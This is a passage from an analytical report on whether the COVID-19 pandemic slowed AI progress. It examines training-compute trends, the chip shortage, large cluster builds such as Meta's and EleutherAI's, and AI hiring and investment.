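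Ten thousand papers is a small part of AI research. The collection covers about 19 months, and at the rates Stanford HAI gives for 2021, researchers would have published between 380,000 and 790,000 AI papers in that time. Work on COVID-19 therefore made up roughly 1 to 3 per cent of the total. The collection will have missed some papers by computer scientists, which lowers this estimate, but it also includes many papers by doctors who used standard AI tools and would not otherwise have been doing AI research, which raises it. In the survey by Gao and colleagues, a third of scientists worked on COVID-19 in some way. The share of effort that moved to COVID-19 was therefore far smaller in AI than in science as a whole, and too small to account for much of the slowdown in 2021 and 2022.

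The medical results were mostly poor. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19* (2021), Roberts and colleagues found 2,212 imaging studies from the first nine months of 2020, of which 62 passed their checks on quality and documentation. They judged none of the models in those 62 fit for use in hospitals, because of flawed methods or biased data.

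DeGrave, Janizek and Lee explained one common failure in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). Developers often took their images of sick and healthy patients from different hospitals. The models learned to tell the hospitals apart, for instance by text markers on the X-rays, and did much worse on images from other hospitals.

Adding AI specialists to a team did not reliably help. Abbonato and colleagues compared the papers by how often other researchers cited them, how much attention they received online and how far their influence spread across disciplines. Teams whose members had published more on AI did worse on all three measures. Including an AI researcher made no significant difference to citations unless that person was among the most cited in the field. Papers did better when they drew on a wider range of knowledge, measured by the variety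 of journals they cited. Citations are an imperfect guide to medical value, but on this evidence the shift of AI researchers to COVID-19 did little harm to AI and did not help medicine much either.

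## Did the training of large models slow?

The compute used in published training runs hardly grew for more than a year after GPT-3, but by 2023 GPT-4 had used about as much as the growth rate since 2018 would have predicted. This pattern is consistent with either a delay of several months in 2021 that developers later made up or no delay. The evidence can't settle which, because the compute estimates are rough and at least one developer kept a finished model private for a year.

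### The largest runs from 2017 to 2023

The table lists record or near-record training runs, using estimates from Epoch AI. The last column gives the training date where the developer disclosed it or other evidence narrows it down.

| Model | Developer | Results appeared | Training compute (FLOP) | Training took place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | DeepMind | Oct 2017 | 6.5 × 10²⁰ (older counts: about 2 × 10²³) | – |
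| AlphaStar | DeepMind | Oct 2019 | 1.1 × 10²³ | – |
| Meena | Google | Jan 2020 | 1.1 × 10²³ | – |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | by May 2020 |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | AI21 Labs | Aug 2021 | 3.7 × 10²³ | – |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft, Nvidia | Oct 2021 | 8.6 × 10²³ | – |
| Gopher | DeepMind | Dec 2021 | 6.3 × 10²³ | Nov–Dec 2020 |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, Peng Cheng Laboratory | Dec 2021 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | – |
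| PaLM | Google | Apr 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | – |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Mar 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | finished by Aug 2022 |

No model in Epoch AI's data that appeared between GPT-3 and August 2021 used more training compute than GPT-3. Jurassic-1 ended that gap after more than fourteen months, with only a fifth more compute than GPT-3. If compute had grown from GPT-3's level by a factor of 4.2 a year, it would have reached Megatron-Turing NLG's level about eight months before that model appeared, and PaLM's about five months before PaLM did. Compute data can reliably reveal only delays of at least half a year, so the first delay is just long enough to detect and the second is slightly too short.

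Gopher makes the gap look less serious. DeepMind's paper on the model says it was trained in November and December 2020, a year before the company announced it. Gopher used twice as much compute as GPT-3, and at the trend growth rate of 4.2 times a year, compute doubles about every six months. DeepMind finished the run about seven months after GPT-3 appeared, and a little longer after GPT-3's training ended. Measured by training date, the frontier was close to its trend at the end of the first pandemic year, although people outside DeepMind couldn't have known that at the time.

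Whether the frontier looks behind the trend in autumn 2021 depends on one model missing from the table. Epoch AI lists FLAN, a Google language model that appeared that September, at 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would put it exactly on the 4.2-times trend and close the gap. But Google built FLAN on the same base model as its chatbot LaMDA, which Epoch AI lists at only 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The lower figure is probably right for both, because it agrees with Google's own account of the chips and time used to train LaMDA.

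### The argument that growth had stalled

Most early arguments about a slowdown used OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, first published in 2018, as their baseline. It compared well-known models released since 2012 and found that the compute used to train the largest ones had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown roughly tenfold each year. AlphaGo Zero, at the end of the series, used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, the image-recognition model at the start. In July 2018, Carey called this rate "astoundingly fast" in *Interpreting AI compute trends* and asked what would follow if it continued.

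Alex Lyzhov argued in 2021 that the growth in training compute measured by OpenAI had not continued. Lyzhov added seven newer models to OpenAI's data and found that the compute used in the largest training run had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times between 2015 and 2018. GPT-3 had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Staying on OpenAI's trend would have required training a model with about 100 times the compute of GPT-3, which Lyzhov thought would cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion. A commenter on the analysis passed on a remark by Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI scaling, that disruptions to supply and demand were one cause of the stall and that it might be temporary.

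The pandemic could explain only part of what Lyzhov described. Lyzhov dated the end of the trend to around May 2018, when OpenAI published it, nearly two years before the first lockdowns.

*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) gives figures that help separate the period before the pandemic from the pandemic itself. It measures compute in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is the work that a machine doing a thousand trillion operations a second completes in a day. OpenAI's trend, in which compute doubled every 3.4 months, implied a model of 20,000 petaFLOPS-days by the day GPT-3 came out. GPT-3 took about 3,600, which put it about eight months behind the trend, and OpenAI had done most of the work before the pandemic. By the end of 2021, the trend implied just over a million petaFLOPS-days. ERNIE 3.0 Titan, the largest model in the paper's table at that point, had used fewer than 12,000,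 which put it about 22 months behind.

On this baseline, most of the shortfall built up during the pandemic, but nobody could have kept to the baseline for long. Lohn and Musser calculate that a model on the trend at the end of 2021 would have cost over $450 million to train at Google's cloud prices, and that by mid-2026 training one would cost more than the annual output of the United States. They expected growth to slow because of the expense, the limited supply of AI chips and the difficulty of coordinating so many processors. Only the chip supply had much to do with the virus.

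Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, reached a similar list of possible reasons using a larger dataset. They found that the compute used to train the largest models had doubled about every ten months since late 2015, compared with every six months for more ordinary ones. They suggested four possible reasons: the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the engineering problems of very large clusters, limits on budgets, and large models that companies had not disclosed. They did not try to measure how much each mattered, and they warned that with so few large models the slower growth might be noise. Gopher is a confirmed case of the fourth reason, at least for the year before DeepMind disclosed it.

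### Why AlphaGo Zero distorts the picture

AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. DeepMind used most of the compute to simulate games for training data, a step language models did not need at the time because they learned from text people had already written. The project was also unusually expensive. Sevilla and colleagues cite an outside estimate of about $35 million, roughly seven times the cost of GPT-3.

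An outlier like this distorts a comparison most when it sits at the boundary between two periods. AlphaGo Zero came out in October 2017, so in Lyzhov's comparison it ended the fast period and began the slow one. This made growth look steeper before 2018 and flatter afterwards.

Excluding the AlphaGo programs changes the result a good deal. The largest remaining model in Epoch AI's data at the start of 2018 is Google's translation system GNMT, at 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. GPT-3 used 47 times as much, or between five and six doublings, whereas Lyzhov found less than one. Sevilla and colleagues ran a similar check on models that set compute records. When they excluded AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, the record doubled every 7.5 months from 2016 to 2022, almost the same as the 7.2 months they found for 2009 to 2016.

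The amount of compute AlphaGo Zero used is also uncertain. Lyzhov's ratio implies about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, and OpenAI's analysis implies a similar amount. Epoch AI's current figure is about 300 times lower, most likely because it counts only the operations that adjusted the network and leaves out the self-play games. Counted that way, GPT-3 used nearly 500 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, or about nine doublings, and there was hardly any stall.

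Both ways of counting are defensible, but the higher figure reflects how wasteful early self-play was more than how fast the field grew. Eric Jang said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that KataGo, a later open-source Go program, cut the compute needed to train a very strong player from scratch by a factor of 40.

### A break before the pandemic

Epoch AI found the 2018 slowdown in frontier growth by excluding AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master and fitting a line with one bend, which matched the data much better than a straight line. The 80 per cent interval for the bend runs from October 2016 to August 2019, entirely before the first cases in Wuhan. With the two AlphaGo models included, the bend stayed at 2018, but the estimate of growth after it was 3.3 times a year instead of 4.2.

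Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, used Epoch AI's data but selected models differently, keeping only those with at least a tenth of the compute of the previous record holder. This analysis also favoured a bend in the trend, at around 2017.

Epoch AI offers a plausible but tentative explanation for the bend. Before 2018, researchers ran experiments that were small compared with what the available hardware allowed, so they could scale up quickly by using more of it. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to arrange. The date of the bend is also less certain than the interval suggests. In an alternative fit that also allowed a sudden jump, the interval for the break ran from September 2014 to June 2020, which includes the first months of the pandemic.

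This is good evidence that the main slowdown came before the virus, but weaker evidence that no further slowdown came with it. A trend line with only one bend can't show a second, smaller slowdown in 2020 or 2021. The growth rate of 4.2 times a year is also an average from 2018 to May 2024, so it includes any harm from the pandemic and any recovery. Comparing a 2021 model with that average can reveal a temporary dip, but not a slowdown that lasted the whole period.

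Record runs can also keep growing during a chip shortage, because a company that cannot get more chips can run the ones it has for longer. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and that longer training accounts for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. Sevilla and colleagues also note that their dataset covers only the final training run, not the earlier runs in which developers try out different settings. A company short of hardware would presumably cut back on experiments to protect its flagship model, and the dataset would not show this.

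### The slowdown of language models in mid-2020

One result does coincide with the pandemic. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis for the ten largest language models at any time, it estimated that growth in training compute slowed in June 2020, with a 90 per cent interval from April 2019 to December 2021. Compute for these models grew about fivefold a year after the slowdown. A single trend line from 2017 to 2024 gives about tenfold a year, so growth before the slowdown must have been at least that fast.

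Epoch AI's explanation is that language models had caught up with the rest of the field in training compute. OpenAI's GPT-1, released in June 2018, used 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, nearly 500 times less than an image-recognition model released the month before. A company could then train its next language model with 100 times more compute and still use hardware that other AI projects had already shown to work. By January 2020 Google's Meena had matched the compute of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, and in May GPT-3 passed both. After that, the compute used to train language models could grow only as fast as the largest clusters did.

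Growth in the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT models slowed abruptly after GPT-3. GPT-2 used about 100 times as much compute as GPT-1, GPT-3 about 160 times as much as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Lohn notes that the gaps between these models lengthened from roughly 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. Growth therefore fell from about 50-fold a year between GPT-2 and GPT-3 to between four- and fivefold a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4. OpenAI could not have kept up the earlier pace in any circumstances, because another year of 50-fold growth would have required a model costing hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021.

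Timing alone cannot show whether catching up or the pandemic caused the bend, because GPT-3 and the first lockdowns arrived within three months of each other. The interval for the bend's date is also more than two and a half years wide, beginning well before the virus and ending after the period when delayed effects should have appeared. Both causes may have contributed.

If the pandemic caused the slowdown, growth should have sped up again once the disruption ended, at least until the lost ground was made up, whereas a slowdown that came because models had caught up should last. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that compute for frontier language models had grown at 5 times a year since 2020 (90 per cent interval: 4 to 6 times). Growth never returned to anything like tenfold a year, although the pandemic had been over for years and companies were spending vastly more. This favours Epoch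 AI's explanation, catching up, for the lasting change. There may also have been a shorter dip, which an average over six years would hide.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

The answer depends heavily on which trend is assumed, as GPT-3 and GPT-4 illustrate. GPT-3 appeared at the end of May 2020 and used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP for training. GPT-4 appeared 2.8 years later, in mid-March 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that it used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If training compute grows by a factor of g each year, the expected level at GPT-4's release is 3 × 10²³ × g^2.8 FLOP.

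GPT-4 used about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3. If training compute grows by a factor of g each year, an increase of that size takes log 67 / log g years, which is 3.6 years when g is 3.2, 2.9 years when g is 4.2 and just under 2.2 years when g is 6.9. GPT-4 came 2.8 years after GPT-3, so it was about 0.8 years early at the first rate, 0.1 years early at the second and 0.6 years late at the third.

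| Growth per year | Models behind the rate | Expected in March 2023 (FLOP) | GPT-4 by release date | GPT-4 by end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 times | notable models, 2010 to June 2020 | 8 × 10²⁴ | 10 months early | 12–17 months early |
| 4.2 times | frontier models since 2018 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2 months early | 4–9 months early |
| 6.9 times | frontier models, 2010 to June 2020 | 7 × 10²⁵ | 7–8 months late | 0–5 months late |

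The last column replaces release dates with training dates. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 by August 2022 and spent the following months testing and adjusting it. Lohn and Musser say that GPT-3 was trained in 2020, so its training ended between January and May of that year, and the two runs ended 2.2 to 2.6 years apart. Training dates are better for judging whether the pandemic held up training, because OpenAI largely chose how long to wait before releasing GPT-4. Using them removes most or all of the delay, even on the steepest trend.

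The rates of 3.2 and 6.9 have the advantage of resting only on models from before the pandemic or just after it began. The rate of 4.2 fits better, but it comes partly from GPT-4 itself, so GPT-4 should lie close to it. Measured against the 6.9 trend, the frontier kept falling further behind. Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023, was between ten and eleven months late, and xAI's Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ in July 2025, was about fifteen months late. On the 4.2 trend, both models were on time to within a month. If the pandemic had caused the shortfall against the faster trend, the shortfall should have stopped growing once the crisis was over. The faster trend had evidently stopped applying for reasons that lasted beyond the pandemic.

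All of these figures are less certain than they look. Epoch AI bases its "speculative" estimate for GPT-4 on second-hand reports of how many chips OpenAI used and for how long, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁶, a range that easily includes all three projections. GPT-4's agreement with the 4.2 trend is mildly reassuring, mainly because models with better-documented compute, such as PaLM, are also fairly close to it.

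Even so, the data are hard to square with a lasting delay of more than about half a year.

### Better algorithms

Compute is only one source of progress. Epoch AI attributes about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the past decade to scale, which leaves about a third for better methods. If the pandemic left researchers with fewer new ideas, the harm might show up in those methods.

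Progress in training methods is usually measured by how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that this amount had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that pace, reaching the same performance takes one-eighth as much compute after two years. But the estimate is an average over eleven years, so it can't show whether progress was slow during the two pandemic years.

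In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT cast doubt on the idea that efficiency had improved steadily. The earlier estimate implied a 22,000-fold gain over the whole period. They tested individual innovations on small models and added others from the literature, but together these explained less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from changes whose benefit grows with model size, above all the switch to the transformer after 2017. Another was training large models on more data, after DeepMind found that developers had been using too little.

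DeepMind tested that finding with Chinchilla, a March 2022 model with a quarter as many parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) as Gopher. Chinchilla used slightly less compute (5.8 × 10²³ FLOP against 6.3 × 10²³) but answered 67.5 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, compared with 60 per cent for Gopher.

If a few large discoveries account for most of the gains, there was no smooth trend for the pandemic to disrupt. We can only ask whether someone would have found the Chinchilla result sooner in normal times. That is possible, since developers had been making their models too large for at least two years, but the obstacle was a mistaken rule of thumb that hardly anyone had questioned.

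Important results also came from much smaller training runs. In November 2020, DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Training it took about a hundredth of the compute used for GPT-3. Lohn and Musser cite AlphaFold as an example of great progress without record-breaking compute.

### Forecasts that progress overtook

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, arranged for professional forecasters to predict the best scores on several AI benchmarks by the end of June 2022. On MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, the best model at the time solved about 7 per cent, and the forecasters expected 12.7 per cent. Google's Minerva reached 50.3 per cent a day before the deadline. On MMLU they expected 57.1 per cent, and Chinchilla scored about ten points higher. But models improved more slowly than the forecasters had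 predicted at recognising images altered to fool them.

These forecasters, like Foretell's, already knew about the pandemic. But their errors do show that language models improved much faster in the pandemic's second and third years than well-informed people expected, which is hard to reconcile with a field in serious trouble. Google made Minerva by training PaLM further on mathematical text, so Minerva also depended on large-scale training.

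A delay of a few months in compute would barely have changed such scores. Lohn calculates from OpenAI's data that raising a training budget from $10 million to $100 million lifts the share of programming problems a model solves from about 64 to 74 per cent. On that curve, a six-month delay, which halves the available compute, would lower the share by about three percentage points.

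## Did the chip shortage hold AI back?

The chip shortage delayed some AI projects by months, but the supply of AI accelerators grew quickly throughout. Nvidia's sales to data centres increased fivefold between 2019 and 2022. Companies with large budgets kept building, while one well-documented small group waited about half a year for hardware and then trained a much smaller model than planned.

### How the shortage arose

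In early 2020, lockdowns closed some of the plants that make and package chips, and shipping slowed. Stocks ran down just as people now working and studying at home began buying computers, screens and games consoles. Demand for PCs rose 13 per cent in 2020, and sales in the last quarter were 26 per cent higher than a year earlier.

Carmakers, by contrast, expected a long slump and cancelled their chip orders, and chipmakers gave the capacity to electronics firms. When car sales recovered later in 2020, the carmakers had to wait behind those customers. A modern car contains more than a thousand chips and can't be finished if an essential one is missing. Ford parked thousands of unfinished vehicles at a racetrack in Kentucky while it waited for chips.

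Several other events made the shortage worse. In September 2020 the US government restricted sales to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, so some of its customers turned to factories elsewhere that were already full. A winter storm in Texas and a fire at a Japanese plant stopped production of car chips in early 2021. Nervous buyers also ordered more than they needed. Customers of Broadcom, a large chip designer, waited about 12 weeks for deliveries in February 2020 and 22 weeks in April 2021.

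Chipmakers could not add capacity quickly because a new factory costs billions of dollars and takes years to build. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other companies design, announced a factory in Arizona in May 2020. It began volume production there in late 2024, more than a year after the shortage ended.

### Older chips and advanced chips

The worst shortages were of cheap chips made with old processes, such as those that control a car's windows or regulate a laptop's power supply. Chipmakers earn little on these, so they had few reasons to build new factories for them. AI accelerators came from different production lines. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, the leading accelerator of the period, with its 7-nanometre process, then among the most advanced.

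Those advanced lines were also busy making phone processors and the main chips for the new PlayStation and Xbox, but accelerators needed little of their capacity. An A100 measures 826 square millimetres, so about 60 fit on a wafer, the silicon disc from which factories cut chips. At roughly $10,000 per chip, all of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for 2021 would equal about a million A100s, or 18,000 wafers. TSMC shipped 14.2 million wafers that year. Most of them used older processes, and some chips on every wafer are faulty, but accelerators would still have taken up only a few per cent of the advanced lines.

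AI developers were therefore competing for a small part of a growing supply. They have since become more important customers. Nvidia (2026) reported data-centre revenue of $62.3 billion for the three months to January 2026, almost six times the figure for all of 2021.

The cryptocurrency boom did less direct harm to AI than the empty store shelves suggested. Miners wanted gaming graphics cards, and Samsung made the chips for Nvidia's gaming cards of that generation, while TSMC made the chips for its data-center cards. The shortage of gaming cards affected students and hobbyists, who often train small models on them, but hardly affected the companies training the largest models.

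However, besides accelerators, each server in an AI data centre contains power regulators, network equipment and other parts that depend on older chips, and a shortage of one cheap component can delay a very expensive machine.

### Sales of accelerators and output of chips

The table compares Nvidia's data-centre revenue with TSMC's output and investment, using the companies' published results. Nvidia's financial years end in late January, so the table lists its fiscal 2021 under 2020. Wafer numbers are in 12-inch equivalents.

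| Year | Nvidia data-centre revenue | Change | TSMC wafers shipped | TSMC investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $3.0 billion | | 10.1 million | $14.9 billion |
| 2020 | $6.7 billion | +124% | 12.4 million | $17.2 billion |
| 2021 | $10.6 billion | +58% | 14.2 million | $30.0 billion |
| 2022 | $15.0 billion | +41% | 15.3 million | $36.3 billion |

Nvidia's data-centre revenue had barely grown in the year before the pandemic. It rose by 124 per cent in 2020, partly because Nvidia bought Mellanox, a maker of network equipment, that April. According to a summary of Nvidia's annual filing by Game Industry Library, Mellanox brought in 10 per cent of the company's revenue that year, or about $1.7 billion. Without Mellanox, data-centre revenue would still have risen by roughly 70 per cent.

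Revenue is an imperfect measure of supply, since a company can also earn more by raising prices. But Nvidia's chips were improving too. The A100, launched in May 2020, can do about 2.5 times as many operations per second as the V100 in the arithmetic most used for training. The computing power Nvidia sold therefore probably grew faster than its revenue.

TSMC's factories stayed open throughout the pandemic. Taiwan avoided a large outbreak until May 2021, and even then the government did not close chip plants. That year Taiwan also had its worst drought in more than half a century, which seriously threatened chipmakers because they wash their wafers in very pure water. TSMC nevertheless shipped 15 per cent more wafers than in 2020 and doubled its investment in two years.

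Demand still exceeded supply. Nvidia set its 2021 sales records "amid continued supply constraints" (CRN, *Nvidia Doubled Workstation GPU Sales Last Year Amid Supply Issues*, 2022). With more parts, the company could presumably have sold more accelerators, but there is no reliable estimate of how many.

Nvidia's supply chain then "swung from severe shortage to excess" in 2022, according to its *2023 Annual Report* (2023). Its stocks of unsold goods and parts doubled to $5.2 billion in a year and its gaming revenue fell by 27 per cent (Nvidia, 2023), but its data-centre revenue kept rising.

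### Data-centre construction and spending

Buildings were harder to keep on schedule than chips, because construction crews couldn't work from home. In January 2020 Facebook planned to invest $17–19 billion that year, mostly in data centres, servers and offices. In late April it cut this to $14–16 billion, because stay-at-home orders had sharply reduced its construction work around the world. Alphabet told investors the same week that it would invest slightly less than in 2019, with most of the cuts to offices. It expected to spend about as much as before on computing, but more of it on servers and less on new buildings.

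The table shows how much each company spent on property and equipment in each calendar year, according to its filings.

| Company | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook (Meta) | $15.1 billion | $15.1 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Alphabet | $23.5 billion | $22.3 billion | $24.6 billion |
| Microsoft | $13.5 billion | $17.6 billion | $23.2 billion |
| Amazon | $16.9 billion | $40.1 billion | $61.1 billion |

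Amazon's figures are a poor measure of AI investment, since more than half of its spending in 2021 went on warehouses and delivery. The other three companies together increased their spending by 5 per cent in 2020 and 21 per cent in 2021. Facebook had the clearest delay, reaching the spending level it had planned for 2020 about a year late, in 2021. Some of that money was for offices that nobody was using, so the delay to its computing capacity was probably shorter.

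Cloud companies also ran short of capacity for a while in the spring of 2020. In late March, customers in parts of Europe reported that they could not start new machines on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft said it was limiting free offers and some resources for new customers, and would give priority to hospitals and emergency services. It also said that use of its cloud services had risen by 775 per cent in places with lockdowns, but soon corrected this to say that the figure referred only to people in Italy using Teams, its video-meeting software, for calls and meetings.

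This rationing affected new and small customers most. OpenAI, the AI company closest to Microsoft, had a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip that includes the V100 and A100). Microsoft had built it solely for OpenAI's use and announced it in May 2020.

### Meta's AI Research SuperCluster

Meta's *Introducing the AI Research SuperCluster* (2022) is the best account of building a large AI cluster during the pandemic. In early 2020, Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, decided to replace its main research cluster. That cluster dated from 2017 and ran 35,000 training jobs a day on 22,000 V100 GPUs. The company wanted a machine that could train models with more than a trillion parameters, and chose to design it from scratch.

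The team started with a shared document and worked entirely remotely. The pandemic and an industry-wide wafer shortage made it hard to get GPUs, optical parts for the network and even construction materials, all of which had to be shipped under new safety rules. The team also had to write new standards for the data centre's cooling, power, cabling and layout. Even so, the cluster was working after about a year and a half.

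By January 2022, Meta's new cluster had 6,080 A100 GPUs in 760 servers. At Nvidia's list price of $199,000 per server, these would have cost about $150 million, less than 1 per cent of what Meta invested in 2021. Meta planned to expand the cluster to 16,000 GPUs during 2022. In early tests, it trained large language models three times as fast as the older equipment, finishing a nine-week run in three weeks.

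Meta does not say how long the project would have taken in normal times, so its account can't be used to work out how much the shortage delayed it. But Meta, a rich company, was able to get thousands of the newest accelerators when chips were at their scarcest.

Meta also didn't have to stop its research while it waited for new chips. Its 22,000 old V100s had a higher theoretical peak speed than the first 6,080 A100s, although their slower network made them less efficient for very large models. If a single training run had used a quarter of the old cluster's peak speed, it would have taken about five days to do as many operations as GPT-3's training required. Yet Meta didn't release its own model of that size, OPT-175B, until May 2022. A lack of chips can't have been the main obstacle, because Meta had owned enough of them since before the pandemic.

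Something similar seems to have been true of Google and DeepMind. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies of how other developers caught up with GPT-3, concludes that access to compute was the main obstacle overall. But the main obstacle at DeepMind and Google's AI laboratories seemed to be that they had not yet recognised how useful such models were and how predictably they improved with size.

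### The long wait for GPT-NeoX-20B

The shortage had a much larger effect on EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who met online in July 2020 and set out to build a free alternative to GPT-3. The pandemic helped create the group, whose members recall that they "didn't exactly have anything better to do". They began with free access to Google chips under a research programme, but these were not enough for a model as large as GPT-3.

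In January 2021 CoreWeave, then a small cloud company, agreed to provide EleutherAI with GPUs at no charge to train a model on the scale of GPT-3. In return, EleutherAI would thank the company publicly, release the model, and produce a smaller version that was easier to run. By late March the software was mostly stable and the group was largely waiting for hardware. In July EleutherAI reported that its code could handle a model with 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3, but that a worldwide GPU shortage was delaying the machines.

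In the meantime, the volunteers used their spare Google chips to train GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and released it that June. It performed about as well as the version of GPT-3 closest to it in size.

CoreWeave's cluster was finally ready in the autumn. EleutherAI spent two weeks getting the unfamiliar network to work and had started training by early November. The run crashed more than once because someone had forgotten to free up storage space. The group had planned to release the model at the end of the year, but the model was still improving, so training continued until late January 2022. EleutherAI released the 20-billion-parameter model, GPT-NeoX-20B, on 9 February.

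EleutherAI blamed "months of chip shortage-induced shipping delays" when it announced the model, along with technical problems and tedious debugging. Of the 13 months since the agreement with CoreWeave, about seven passed between the software becoming mostly stable and the start of training. Some of that time went on unfinished code and setting up the cluster, and the members were working in their spare time, so the shortage itself probably delayed the model by about half a year. The group itself chose the last few weeks of delay.

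The lack of hardware almost certainly limited the model's size as well. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, report training on twelve servers with eight A100s each, or 96 in total. Meta had 63 times as many. Each of EleutherAI's chips sustained 117 trillion operations per second, so the time needed to train a model with GPT-3's compute would have been:

3.1 × 10²³ FLOP ÷ (96 × 1.17 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second) ≈ 2.8 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 320 days

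GPT-NeoX-20B needed about two months of uninterrupted training on the same machines. Sid Black, who led the work, later estimated a 40 to 50 per cent chance that the team had the skills to reproduce GPT-3 and lacked only the hardware. That may be optimistic, since the team never faced the engineering problems of the larger model.

Money limited the project too. CoreWeave was donating the use of its chips, so the size of the cluster depended on CoreWeave's budget as well as on how many chips were available to buy. Amazon had been renting out servers with eight A100s since November 2020 for about $33 an hour. At that price, and at the speed EleutherAI achieved, training GPT-3 would have cost about $3 million. With that much money, EleutherAI might have avoided the long wait for deliveries, if Amazon had enough servers free. It didn't have the money, so it had to use donated hardware whenever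 it arrived.

The half-year delay also hurt safety research. Black and colleagues wanted to give researchers outside the big companies a large, free model to examine, especially those studying AI safety and how models work internally. These researchers had few alternatives in 2021, because almost all of the largest models were closed to outsiders or available only through a company's paid service.

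### Did the gap between the best AI and the rest widen?

In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern Branwen argued that the gap between the best AI and the AI most people encountered was the widest it had been in a long time. Branwen attributed this partly to COVID-19 "distracting everyone" and partly to the GPU shortage. Many people had never obtained an A100, and five-year-old V100s were still in heavy use.

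The most advanced AI was far ahead of the AI most people used. In the spring of 2022, few people outside Google could use PaLM, while millions talked to simple voice assistants. The shortage widened this gap in at least two ways. It delayed GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest language model of its kind that anyone could freely download when it came out. It also made such models harder to run. According to Black and colleagues, the cheapest way to run GPT-NeoX-20B was on one professional graphics card or two top gaming cards, and resellers had asked up to four times the official price for gaming cards during the shortage.

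But most of the gap had other causes. The companies with the best models chose not to release them, citing the risk of misuse, and also had commercial reasons to keep them private. Few universities could have afforded to train a model like GPT-3 even if chips had been plentiful. Laboratories normally keep expensive equipment for years, so the use of V100s in 2022 is weak evidence of a shortage.

The gap in freely available models also narrowed quickly once well-funded organisations decided to close it. Meta offered OPT-175B to researchers in May 2022, while chips were still scarce. It had trained the model in 33 days on 992 A100s, a sixth of the number in its new cluster. That summer an international group of researchers released BLOOM, a model of similar size trained on a French public supercomputer with €3 million in support from state agencies. By the end of the year GPT-NeoX-20B had dropped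 from first place among freely available models to a tie for sixth.

The claim about distraction is harder to test, and Branwen offers little evidence for it beyond personal observation. Few AI researchers switched to studying the virus. The pandemic may well have kept the public and the press from noticing what GPT-3 could do, but that would have affected how people saw AI more than how fast it advanced.

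Large buyers did get more chips, and the examples of Meta and EleutherAI suggest that they got them sooner. They could order thousands at a time, pay well in advance and deal directly with Nvidia, which had helped design Meta's previous cluster. Google also had the advantage of designing its own accelerators. But Nvidia does not publish how it divides scarce chips among its customers, so there is no proof that it served the largest ones first. Two projects are too few to show how long universities and small companies typically waited.

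## What happened to AI hiring and investment?

US employers advertised fewer AI jobs in 2020 than in 2019, the clearest dip in AI activity during the pandemic. Job postings recovered in 2021, when private investment in AI also roughly doubled as part of a wider venture capital boom. Investment fell in 2022 and job postings fell in 2023, after interest rates rose, but the leading models kept improving quickly. Job postings and start-up funding are therefore weak indicators of how fast the most advanced AI is improving.

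### Fewer advertised jobs

US employers posted 325,724 AI jobs in 2019 and 300,999 in 2020, according to data from the analytics firm Burning Glass that Stanford HAI published. That is a fall of 7.6 per cent. Stanford HAI reports 8.2 per cent because it divided the drop by the 2020 number instead of the 2019 one. AI's share of all US postings also fell, for the first time in six years, so employers cut AI postings by a larger proportion than job postings in general. The share did not fall in any of the other five countries in the data.

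In August 2020 François Chollet, the Google engineer who created Keras, a popular tool for building neural networks, wrote that somewhat fewer people were doing deep learning (machine learning with large neural networks) than six months earlier, for the first time since at least 2010. Chollet argued that many smaller companies had found they could do without it and cut it when they downsized. The Next Web (2020) reported the remark along with Chollet's data showing that LinkedIn job postings mentioning deep-learning software had collapsed since February. Job postings don't measure how many people hold jobs, so the claim that fewer people were working in the field was an informed guess.

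The explanation is still plausible, since Campello and colleagues found that firms short of finance cut skilled hiring the most. Uber closed its AI research laboratory in May 2020, after its taxi business had collapsed and while it was laying off about 3,000 people. But such cuts did not necessarily remove researchers from the field. Kenneth Stanley, one of the laboratory's founding members, moved to OpenAI that year.

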